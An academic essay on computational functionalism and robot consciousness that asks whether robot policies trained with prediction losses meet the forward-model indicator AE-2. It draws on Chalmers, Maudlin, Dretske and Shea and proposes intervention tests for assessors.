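Idle parts may still matter to a functionalist. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock is in a slightly different physical state in each of four minutes. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth B, the rock has gone through ABAB. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that this matches only one run of the program. A system implements a program only if it would also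 change correctly from other states and with other inputs. A wind-up toy could go through the same states as a person without being a cognitive system, because it can follow only one sequence of states.

So for Chalmers, what a system would do in other circumstances is part of what it computes. Anyone who ignores idle parts, as Maudlin does, but still wants a computational theory has to explain why the rock isn't running every program. Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument only in a footnote, where he says it needs its own detailed treatment.

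Chalmers also requires separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Otherwise a device that did little more than record its inputs could implement far more complex programs. This requirement lets us treat the prediction branch as a separate part, and in Ma and colleagues' policies nothing the robot does depends on its output. The deleted branch fails Maudlin's test because it isn't running. It would still fail Chalmers's if the engineers put it back and ran it, because neither perception nor movement would change.

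A branch that runs only so that people can look at its output resembles another of Chalmers's examples. Two programs output zero for every number, but one of them first works out whether the number is prime, so they perform different computations. Similarly, a robot with a running branch computes something that a robot without one doesn't. It may well contain a model of output-input contingencies, but it doesn't use that model in control.

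*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) rejects Chalmers's answer to Putnam. Suppose that a robot with a flexible program experiences bright red while it looks at a red square. Bishop deletes, one at a time, the state changes that the program never makes with this input, until the robot is as inflexible as the wind-up toy. If flexibility is necessary for experience, one of these deletions must have altered the experience of red, even though the robot never used the deleted state changes. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that unused state changes make no difference to experience. This is a problem for functionalism, because Putnam's matching would then be enough for experience, and the rock would have the experience too.

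Bishop supports the argument with a second case, in which a damaged camera link gives the program the numbers for a red square whatever is in front of the robot. The program works as before, so its experience shouldn't change, even though the robot has become insensitive to its surroundings. This case is less convincing than the gradual deletions, which remove the program's flexibility. With the link damaged, the program would still respond to other numbers if it received them. Chalmers had already made a similar point about people who can't see, hear or move, whose brains would still respond to stimulation of the optic nerve or visual cortex.

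Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep a computational theory while accepting that consciousness depends on activity. On Klein's account, the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. Olympia's spare copies would then be unnecessary for the computation. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that this attempt fails. *Conscious Computations* instead objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

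An assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute to judge a deleted branch.

| Forward model | Computes a prediction now | Could change perception or movement |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted after training | no | no |
| Left in place, switched off | no | no |
| Running for display only | yes | no |
| On standby | no | yes |
| Running and correcting movements | yes | yes |

The answer depends on who is right only when the model is on standby. The τ0-WM system, for instance, calls its simulator only when the policy's proposals fail a quick test. As long as they pass, the simulator is inactive, like Olympia's spare copies, but it could change what the robot does if they failed. Chalmers would count the simulator as part of what the robot computes. Maudlin would say it makes no difference to any experience the robot has in the meantime, and Klein would presumably agree, since nothing in the simulator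 is changing.

A comparator that finds no error still computes the prediction and subtracts it from the observation, so it is not on standby in this sense. A robot whose predictions keep coming true is therefore still using its model.

### What training selected

Maudlin argues against the view that running a program is enough for consciousness. His argument is less of a problem for functionalists who care about the causal structure that produces behaviour, since they can agree that Olympia's idle copies are irrelevant. But unlike those copies, a deleted prediction branch was active during training, and the robot's movements would probably be different if it hadn't been.

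Fred Dretske's theory of behaviour, from his 1988 book, includes causes of this kind. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before its effect, and the effect regularly follows it. A structuring cause is the reason the trigger produces that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

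In a robot, the camera image triggers the push, and training is why this image triggers this push. A prediction loss that shaped the weights is one of the structuring causes. Through this loss, the way blocks respond to pushes helped determine which push the robot makes now. The robot may push the middle of the west face partly because its predictions about pushes elsewhere were wrong during training.

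Dretske uses the distinction to argue that facts about what an internal state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger that behaviour. A follower of Dretske might therefore say that the robot's forward model was used in control, and that this use took place during training.

However, Dretske's theory also gives representations a causal role in present behaviour. A state acquires a representational function when learning gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates. Suppose that one of the policy's features becomes active whenever the gripper is south of the block, and training connects this feature to a detour round to the west. Training made the connection because of what the feature indicates, and the feature then triggers the detour each time. The deleted prediction helped to structure the policy but will never occur again,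 so it triggers nothing. The remaining feature represents where the gripper is, not what a push from there would do.

Whether training could have selected a feature for representing what a push would do depends on how the engineers connected prediction to action. If the prediction branch and the action part share only the features of the current image, the prediction loss favours features that help to forecast the scene, and the action loss connects them to movements because this helps the policy imitate people. Neither loss selects a feature for controlling movement *because* it represents the movement's result. Such selection is more likely when the prediction error also passes back through the action. Even then, each training step adjusts many weights at once, so perhaps no single feature has a history that fits Dretske's account.

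A part can also keep a function it no longer performs. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we say it has failed. Features that training shaped to supply a predictor might likewise keep that function after engineers delete the predictor. But containing parts with a modelling function isn't enough for AE-2, which requires a system to use its model.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) proposes an extension of Dretske's account in response to a common criticism that also applies here. Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know what the state's content contributes to each particular movement. A prediction loss can likewise explain only why the robot generally pushes well, whereas the uses that Butlin and colleagues consider characteristic concern particular events.

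### What the policy has absorbed

The implicit reading concerns the policy that remains once the predictor is gone. To send a block east, the trained policy pushes the block's west face. Perhaps the policy has a practical grasp of what its movements do, like the knowledge that sensorimotor theorists attribute to perceivers.

Action chunks give this idea some support. When a policy produces 32 actions from a single image, the twentieth has to suit the positions where the first nineteen leave the gripper and the block. The policy has no image of that later scene, so it seems to need some information about the effects of its own movements. But it could also be reproducing a familiar sequence, which would not require that information.

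In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a structure a representation must explain how it serves as one in the system, and not merely as a cause. He doubts that this can be done for the knowledge supposedly spread through a network's weights. The weights dispose the network to respond in certain ways, but a disposition can be useful without representing the facts that make it useful.

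Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes a related point about the firing pin of a rifle. The pin moves when somebody pulls the trigger, but a description of how each part moves the next already explains everything the pin does, so nothing is gained by saying that it represents the trigger. There is more reason to say that a robot policy has representations, because it can get a block to the same place from many starting positions and with different movements, and training has reinforced this result. Shea thinks it can be helpful to explain a system's success by what its internal states represent when it produces an outcome this reliably and learning, evolution, design or its own survival has stabilised the behaviour.

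By this standard, a policy can represent the position of a block. For it to contain a *model* of how the block responds to pushes, relations between its internal states have to match relations in the world, and the policy has to use the match. Shea illustrates the difference with the philosopher Robert Cummins's example of a driverless car, which Ramsey also discusses. The car's front wheels are turned by a pin that runs along a winding slit in a card. If the bends in the slit match the bends in a track, the car gets round without touching the sides. The car can't see the track. Cogs on the rear axle draw the card past the pin as the wheels turn, so the distance the car has travelled determines which part of the slit steers it.

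Shea regards the card as a representation that the car uses, provided the car's task is to reach the end of the track and the pin starts in the right place. Distances on the card match distances on the track, and the car relies on this match to get from one pin position to the next. If the car instead detected its location at every moment and set the pin accordingly, the distances would still match, but the car would not be exploiting the match.

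A policy that takes a new picture before every chunk resembles the car that keeps detecting its location. Its weights may contain a structure that matches the way blocks respond to pushes, but the policy doesn't use that structure to find out where its last push moved the block, because the picture shows it. A robot with a forward model in its control loop is closer to the car with the cogs, since it uses its own movement to get from one estimate to the next. The same is true of the Dreamer agents, if their recurrent states depend on the last action.

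Successful pushing is not enough to show that a policy contains such a structure. Shea rejects the idea that a correspondence can consist solely in how later processes respond to each internal state. If that were enough, a table listing the right movement for every possible image would contain a model of pushing, even though the relations between its entries had no effect on anything. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) discusses Cummins's more general complaint that theories that define a representation's content by its use make explanations in terms of content empty. If "the policy has absorbed the contingencies" just means that the robot acts as they require, it can't explain why the robot acts so well.

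Shea's discussion of habits shows what such a policy may lack. A thirsty animal that finds water by taking a certain action may come to value the action without recording what it led to. It will still tend to take that action when it is no longer thirsty, and will need several disappointing trials to stop. An animal that models the effects of its actions can stop at once, because it can work out that the action leads to water, which it no longer wants. The first animal learned from the consequences of its actions, as the policy learned from its prediction errors, but it kept only a preference for the action.

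In *Representation and unexploited content*, Robert Cummins and colleagues argue that a representation can have content that the system containing it can't currently exploit. They think any theory of content suitable for cognitive science must allow for this, and that teleosemantics, which derives content from biological or learned functions, can't. Their view could support the implicit reading. Suppose the prediction branch needed information about how slippery the table was, and the remaining features still encode this in a form the action part can't use. On their view, the policy might still represent the slipperiness.

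Zhu and colleagues' unified network is a better example, because when it is run only as a policy, the whole forward model remains in its weights, unused. Someone who accepts unexploited content can say that the network still contains a model of output-input contingencies, and so meets the first clause of AE-2. But it fails the second clause, which requires the system to use the model. If we reject unexploited content, the first clause is in doubt as well.

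The implicit reading could succeed in one way. While choosing an action, the part of the network that remains might compute what a push would do, and choose differently if the result were different. This could happen even if the engineers didn't design it or know about it. Such a computation would meet Ramsey's demand, because it would guide the choice by representing what the push leads to. It would also meet both clauses of AE-2, assuming that choosing a movement counts as control. But the robot would then qualify because of something it computes while it acts, which is the computational reading. Prediction during training would explain how the robot came to compute it.

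### Two policies with the same weights

The difference between these readings is clearer when we compare two policies that differ only in their history. We can build such a pair from the small network with three weights. Suppose one network trains on both losses and ends with $w = 0.8$, $u = 0.625$ and $v = 1.25$. For an input of 1, its action is $uw = 0.5$ and its prediction is $vw = 1$, both correct. The engineers then delete $v$.

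The other network never had a prediction output. By chance, its weights start at $w = 0.8$ and $u = 0.625$. It already produces the demonstrated action, so the gradient of the action loss is zero and training does not change the weights. For every input, both networks now have the same internal state $z = 0.8x$ and produce the same action $a = 0.5x$.

For a full-sized policy, such a coincidence is practically impossible, but an engineer can easily make a third twin by copying the first policy's weights onto a robot that has never run a prediction loss.

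On the computational reading, all three must receive the same verdict, because they perform the same computation on the current input and would do so on any other. Maudlin and Chalmers disagree about whether it matters what a system would do with other inputs, but that doesn't affect the comparison, since all three would do the same. They also receive the same verdict on the implicit reading, as long as it depends only on what their features carry and how the action part uses them. If one of them computes the effects of a push while it chooses an action, so do the others.

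The historical reading can separate the first policy from the chance twin, because prediction errors helped to select only the first policy's features. The copy is harder to judge. A historical theory could say that it inherits the original's functions, much as an animal's heart has its function because of what hearts did for its ancestors. Denying this would be awkward, because engineers usually train a policy on one set of computers and then load the weights onto robots. If copies didn't inherit functions, hardly any working robot would have the functions that training selected.

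Shea accepts that a complex system formed by accident would represent nothing at first, but would soon start to once it had learned from feedback or its actions had helped it survive. The chance twin can't learn while it runs, because its weights are fixed, but its engineers might keep it because it moves blocks successfully, which could give it a function by design. That function would be moving blocks, and the twin would still have no history of prediction. Anyone who counts that history as "use" in the sense of AE-2 therefore has to say that the first policy uses a forward model and the chance twin doesn't.

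An assessor could not find this difference by examining the two policies and would have to read the training records. That is acceptable for a theory about what states represent, since two identical photographs can show different people if each is of a different identical twin. It may not be acceptable for an indicator of consciousness.

Maudlin considers a newly created, exact replica of a person's brain. If thinking about water requires some past connection with water, the replica may be unable to think that ice is made of water. Yet Maudlin's best guess is that being the replica would feel exactly like being the original. A system's history could therefore help determine what its states are about without affecting what it experiences. Shea's theory doesn't contradict this, because Shea deliberately leaves consciousness out of it.

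Butlin and colleagues have a further reason to resist the historical reading, since they worded AE-2 so that replacing the camera with a recording that happened to match its input would make no difference. If a prediction loss counted as use by itself, the trained policy would satisfy AE-2 and an identical policy that arose by chance would not, although both perform the same computations. A functionalist who thinks history matters to consciousness can accept this result, but only by giving up the computational functionalism from which Butlin and colleagues derived their indicators.

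## How can an assessor tell whether a prediction is used?

Someone who counts only present computation still has to find out what a particular robot computes, and whether its predictions make any difference to how it moves. Success rates and component names are poor guides. A better procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which components belong to the system.
2. Trace whether anything the system predicts can reach its state estimate or its action.
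3. Check that the prediction changes when the robot's own action changes.
4. Alter the prediction while the robot acts, without changing any weights.
5. Work out whether the robot uses the prediction for comparison, correction or planning.

### Tracing the path

When a single network connects the camera to the motors, the boundary is easy to draw, and an assessor can sometimes tell from the wiring, without an experiment, whether a prediction is used. *MT-WAM* (2026) describes a policy in which, as in Fast-WAM, the action part can't read the future frames, so removing them at run time takes no information away from it.

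The same policy shows why the assessor has to follow every path. It also learns by predicting motion and visual features of future images. The parts that output these predictions don't run when the robot acts, but a branch that computes motion features does. The action part uses that branch's internal states, which were shaped by learning to predict, to produce every action.

The system in *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) can generate future frames for people to look at, but it produces its actions by a separate route. If an operator watches them and stops the robot when the frames look wrong, the prediction affects the robot's movement, but only a system that includes the operator is using it.

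To check that a prediction depends on the robot's own action, the assessor gives the predictor the same picture with two different actions that should have different results. The predictions will differ if the predictor is a forward model and stay the same if it is a forecast. The assessor has to set the actions instead of using ones the network generates. A network that generates video and action together can produce matching pairs even if neither affects the other, because both depend on the same picture and instruction.

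Knowing which software a robot runs isn't enough either. *R²-WAM* (2026) notes that the code for Fast-WAM can take the robot's action as an input to its video predictions, although the published results come from a version that doesn't. This difference matters on the historical reading, because only the version with the action input trains a forward model, but not on the computational reading, because Fast-WAM doesn't generate video while it acts.

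### Retraining and switching off

*Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, points out that removing a prediction loss requires retraining the policy, whereas bypassing a prediction branch tests a computation with the learned weights fixed. To see the difference, let $S(\theta, r)$ be the success rate of a robot with weights $\theta$, where $r$ is 1 if a prediction reaches the action at run time and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\theta_P$ be the weights after training with a prediction loss and $\theta_A$ the weights after training on actions alone. Retraining measures

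$$S(\theta_P, 0) - S(\theta_A, 0),$$

and switching off measures

$$S(\theta_P, 1) - S(\theta_P, 0).$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of attempts when trained on actions alone, 80% when trained with the prediction loss but run without predictions, and 82% when it also predicts at run time. Someone who compares only the first and last figures might attribute the whole 22-point gain to run-time prediction, although 20 of those points come from training with the loss.

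The two measurements can also give opposite results. The video-prediction branch in *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) is used only in training, so switching it off afterwards can't change any action, however much the loss improved the weights. Conversely, a controller with a hand-written model of the robot's body has no prediction loss to remove, but it can't work without that model.

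An assessor who adopts the computational reading needs a test that keeps the weights fixed, such as Tang and colleagues' test with altered futures. The retraining result is relevant on the historical reading, but even a large difference doesn't show that training selected any feature because it represents the effects of actions.

### What a change in behaviour should look like

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property of its input. The internal states must carry information about the property, which a probe can detect. The model must use this information for its task. And the states must be able to misrepresent the property, so that the model treats an input as having a property it lacks.

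Harding proposes testing for use by reducing the information about one property, leaving other information unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" rather than "are" because it represents the subject as singular. Without that information, it should give the two words similar probabilities. If it gives "was" a high probability, the intervention has probably damaged something else. A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting a mistaken state and checking whether the output improves.

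For a robot, the expected change can be a number. In the ruler example, the hand should stop at 12 cm, the forward model predicts 12, the sensor reads 13, and the filter's estimate is 12.25. Suppose the assessor replaces the prediction with 16 and leaves everything else alone. The estimate becomes

$$16 + 0.25\,(13 - 16) = 15.25,$$

so the robot should pull the hand back by 3.25 cm instead of 0.25. A robot that relies on the sensor alone would pull it back by 1 cm in both cases.

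Harding's test for use looks for worse performance, which is too narrow for AE-2 because a robot can use a prediction and fail because of it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round and reliably gets lost, but is still using the map. Yetman therefore requires a representation to make robust behaviour possible, but doesn't require that behaviour to succeed. An assessor of AE-2 should likewise look for a predictable change in movement, whether or not it helps the robot.

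Yetman's four conditions for representation don't include the possibility of misrepresentation. Testing for it is still useful for AE-2, because a robot can detect an outside push only if it has an expectation that can be wrong.

### How the tests can mislead

Probes can find information that the robot doesn't use. In controlled tests with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could recover a property with high accuracy even when the network didn't need it for its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that such information may be left over from earlier processing. Robot policies trained with a prediction loss are especially likely to contain unused information, because the loss rewards encoding information about the future whether or not the part of the policy that chooses actions needs it.

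Interventions have the opposite weakness, since a robot may fail simply because an input is unfamiliar. If an assessor replaces a prediction with zeros and the arm misses the block, the cause may be the unfamiliar zeros rather than the loss of the prediction. Zhou and colleagues attribute their poor results with zeros and placeholders to the video network never having received such inputs in pretraining. Their policies had trained with these substitutes, so a policy that first receives them at run time might do even worse.

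Substituting a real prediction from another episode is safer, because it is wrong but still resembles the policy's usual inputs. The assessor can also make random changes of the same size for comparison, as Harding describes. Tang and colleagues took a related precaution by preserving the mean and variance of each channel when they mixed noise into the predicted futures.

A test can also miss a prediction that the robot does use. Harding warns of "false negatives", where an intervention has no effect because it doesn't reach the information in the form that the rest of the system reads. A backup can also cause a false negative. Suppose a robot estimates the block's position with a forward model, but extrapolates from the last two images whenever the model returns nothing. If the assessor switches the model off, the backup takes over and the robot pushes as well as before, so it looks as though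 the robot never used the model. Substituting a false prediction would reveal more, because this backup takes over only when the prediction is missing. If the robot averages the two estimates instead, the assessor has to disable each one separately and then both together.

A comparator can also seem useless if every prediction comes true during the test, because the error is then zero and removing the comparator makes no difference. The assessor has to knock the block and see whether the robot responds differently with the comparator than without it.

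### Comparison, correction or planning

The way an intervention changes the robot's behaviour helps to show what the prediction is used for. Suppose the assessor adds 4 cm to both the predicted and the measured position of the hand, raising them from 12 and 13 cm to 16 and 17 cm. The difference is still 1 cm, so a comparator that only raises alarms behaves as before. A Kalman filter, however, now estimates the position as 16.25 cm instead of 12.25 cm, so the robot corrects its movement.

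In a planner, changing the predicted result of one candidate push can change which push the robot makes, but only if the change comes before the robot chooses. For example, once Cosmos Policy has begun its two-second movement, altering the prediction has no effect until the next decision.

The same false prediction can have opposite effects on a planner and an explicit WAM. Suppose both have to move the block east, and the assessor changes the prediction to show it going north. The planner should reject the push, because the predicted result is now wrong for the task. The WAM should push the block north, because it generates actions to match the predicted future. Both robots use the prediction, but a simulator that tests candidate actions, like the one that *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes in the τ0 system, is better evidence for AE-2.

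### The controller beneath the policy

Many robots have several components between camera and motors rather than a single network. *HWAM* (2026) describes a common arrangement for humanoids, in which the policy outputs reference movements and a lower-level controller adapts them to the body and drives the joints. If that controller contains a forward model and the policy doesn't, the verdict depends on whether the assessor counts the controller as part of the system being assessed.

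Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, is a well-documented example. According to Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*, it runs model-predictive control with a model of how the robot's actions will affect its state, a description close to the wording of AE-2. The model covers the motion of every joint and the forces between the robot and an object it carries, so Atlas can shift its weight back before it picks up something heavy. In one simulation, a basketball hits Atlas at 20 metres per second while the robot is standing on one foot. Atlas falls without a long pole but keeps its balance when holding one, because the controller uses the pole's inertia.

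In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute (2025) presented a learned policy for Atlas, which Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes in detail. The policy receives images, body readings and an instruction, and outputs positions for the grippers and neck and poses for the torso, hands and feet. The robot usually executes 24 actions, or 0.8 seconds of movement, before the policy runs again. Engineers recorded the policy's training demonstrations with a remote-control system built on the predictive controller, and the policy commands the robot through the same interface, so the controller very probably runs beneath the policy.

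The policy itself appears to have no forward model. Early versions couldn't recover when a part fell or a lid closed, and the engineers fixed this by adding demonstrations of such recoveries, without changing the algorithm.

Some of Atlas's behaviours may not use the predictive controller. Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* quotes engineers who say that Atlas learned to lift a refrigerator by reinforcement learning in simulation. *HEX* (2026) describes another humanoid system, in which the controller beneath the policy was also trained by reinforcement learning and uses feedback to keep the robot balanced. A network trained this way might contain a forward model, but it doesn't need one, so the assessor has to check the controller behind each behaviour.

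If the predictive controller counts as part of the system, there is a very good case that Atlas meets AE-2. But the same case could be made for the controller with no learned policy above it, and for the cruise control. An assessor who excludes the controller needs a principled reason for doing so.

A model can satisfy AE-2 even if engineers wrote it by hand. AE-2's wording doesn't mention learning, and a functionalist who considers only present computations can't distinguish a learned model from a hand-written one that computes the same thing. A fast controller that works below the level of decisions isn't ruled out either. Much of the cerebellum's work fits that description, and nobody concludes that the cerebellum isn't part of the person.

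Suppose an assessor concludes that a robot's policy pursues goals flexibly and that its controller contains a forward model. These findings count towards the consciousness of one candidate only if the policy and controller belong to one system in the relevant sense. A reasonable test of this is whether the controller's predictions, or the errors in them, reach the processes that made the policy a candidate.

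In people, the results of prediction seem to reach the rest of the mind, since they affect where people think an unseen hand is and how strongly they feel their own touch. In Atlas, as Boston Dynamics describes it, the policy sends commands to the controller and receives images and body readings. The controller's predictions seem to affect the policy only through how the body moves, much as anti-lock brakes affect a driver.

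A possible exception is that the body readings may include estimates that the lower layer has already corrected with a model, in which case some of the model's results would reach the policy. An assessor could test this by giving the lower layer a false prediction and checking whether the policy's input changes before the body has had time to move.

This principle goes beyond the wording of AE-2, which requires only use "in perception or control". It does not exclude the cruise control, whose prediction reaches every part of the machine. But without the principle, engineers could make a sophisticated policy a better candidate for consciousness by putting a standard balance controller beneath it, even if the policy itself stayed the same.

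The assessor should therefore draw the same boundary around the system for every indicator. If the system is the whole robot, its outputs are joint forces, and the controller's model counts. If the system is only the policy, its outputs are reference poses, and the controller is part of its surroundings. *HWAM* notes that the robot's motion can differ from the reference pose, so a forward model inside the policy would have to predict what follows from that pose, including how the controller responds.

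Some recent designs put prediction in the upper layer. *ζ₀* (2026) addresses how a humanoid's high-level policy can anticipate the consequences of its own commands. In *HEX*, a component of the policy forecasts the body's future states and passes the resulting features to the part that generates actions. These predictions reach the policy wherever the assessor draws its boundary. But the forecast in *HEX* comes before the action it helps to generate, so it presumably can't depend on that action and could still fail the check for a forward model.

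### Verdicts for five kinds of robot

The readings disagree most about direct policies, because the other four kinds of robot still run a model or a forecast while they act. For a planner or a policy with a comparator, the details of the prediction matter more than which reading the assessor chooses.

| Robot | Computational reading | Historical reading | Implicit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy with a prediction loss | No. The policy computes no prediction, or its actions don't depend on one. | Possibly, if the loss trained a forward model whose errors shaped the actions. No, if it trained only a forecast. | Unproven. The policy qualifies if it works out the effects of its actions while choosing them, but then it also meets the computational reading. |
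| Explicit WAM | Borderline. Its actions depend on a forecast, so it qualifies only if an inverse dynamics model counts. | Borderline. Training selected the action part for turning futures into movements, not for predicting results. | Borderline. It has learned which movements produce which changes, but applies this in the inverse direction. |
| Policy with a comparator | Yes, if the prediction depends on the robot's own action. Doubtful, if it is only a forecast. | Yes, on the same condition, because training or design gave the model this job. | Yes, on the same condition. The model is explicit, so the assessor needn't look for a hidden one. |
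| Planner | Yes, if choosing a movement counts as control. The case is stronger if the robot replans during the movement. | Yes, on the same condition. Planning only during training may also count. | Yes, on the same condition, while the model runs. Unproven, if the robot planned only in training. |
| Learned policy above a model-based controller | Yes for the whole robot. No for the policy alone, unless the controller's predictions or errors reach it. | Yes for the whole robot, by design. No for the policy alone, unless its own training included a forward model. | Yes for the whole robot. Unproven for the policy alone, since commands that suit the controller could be learned habits. |
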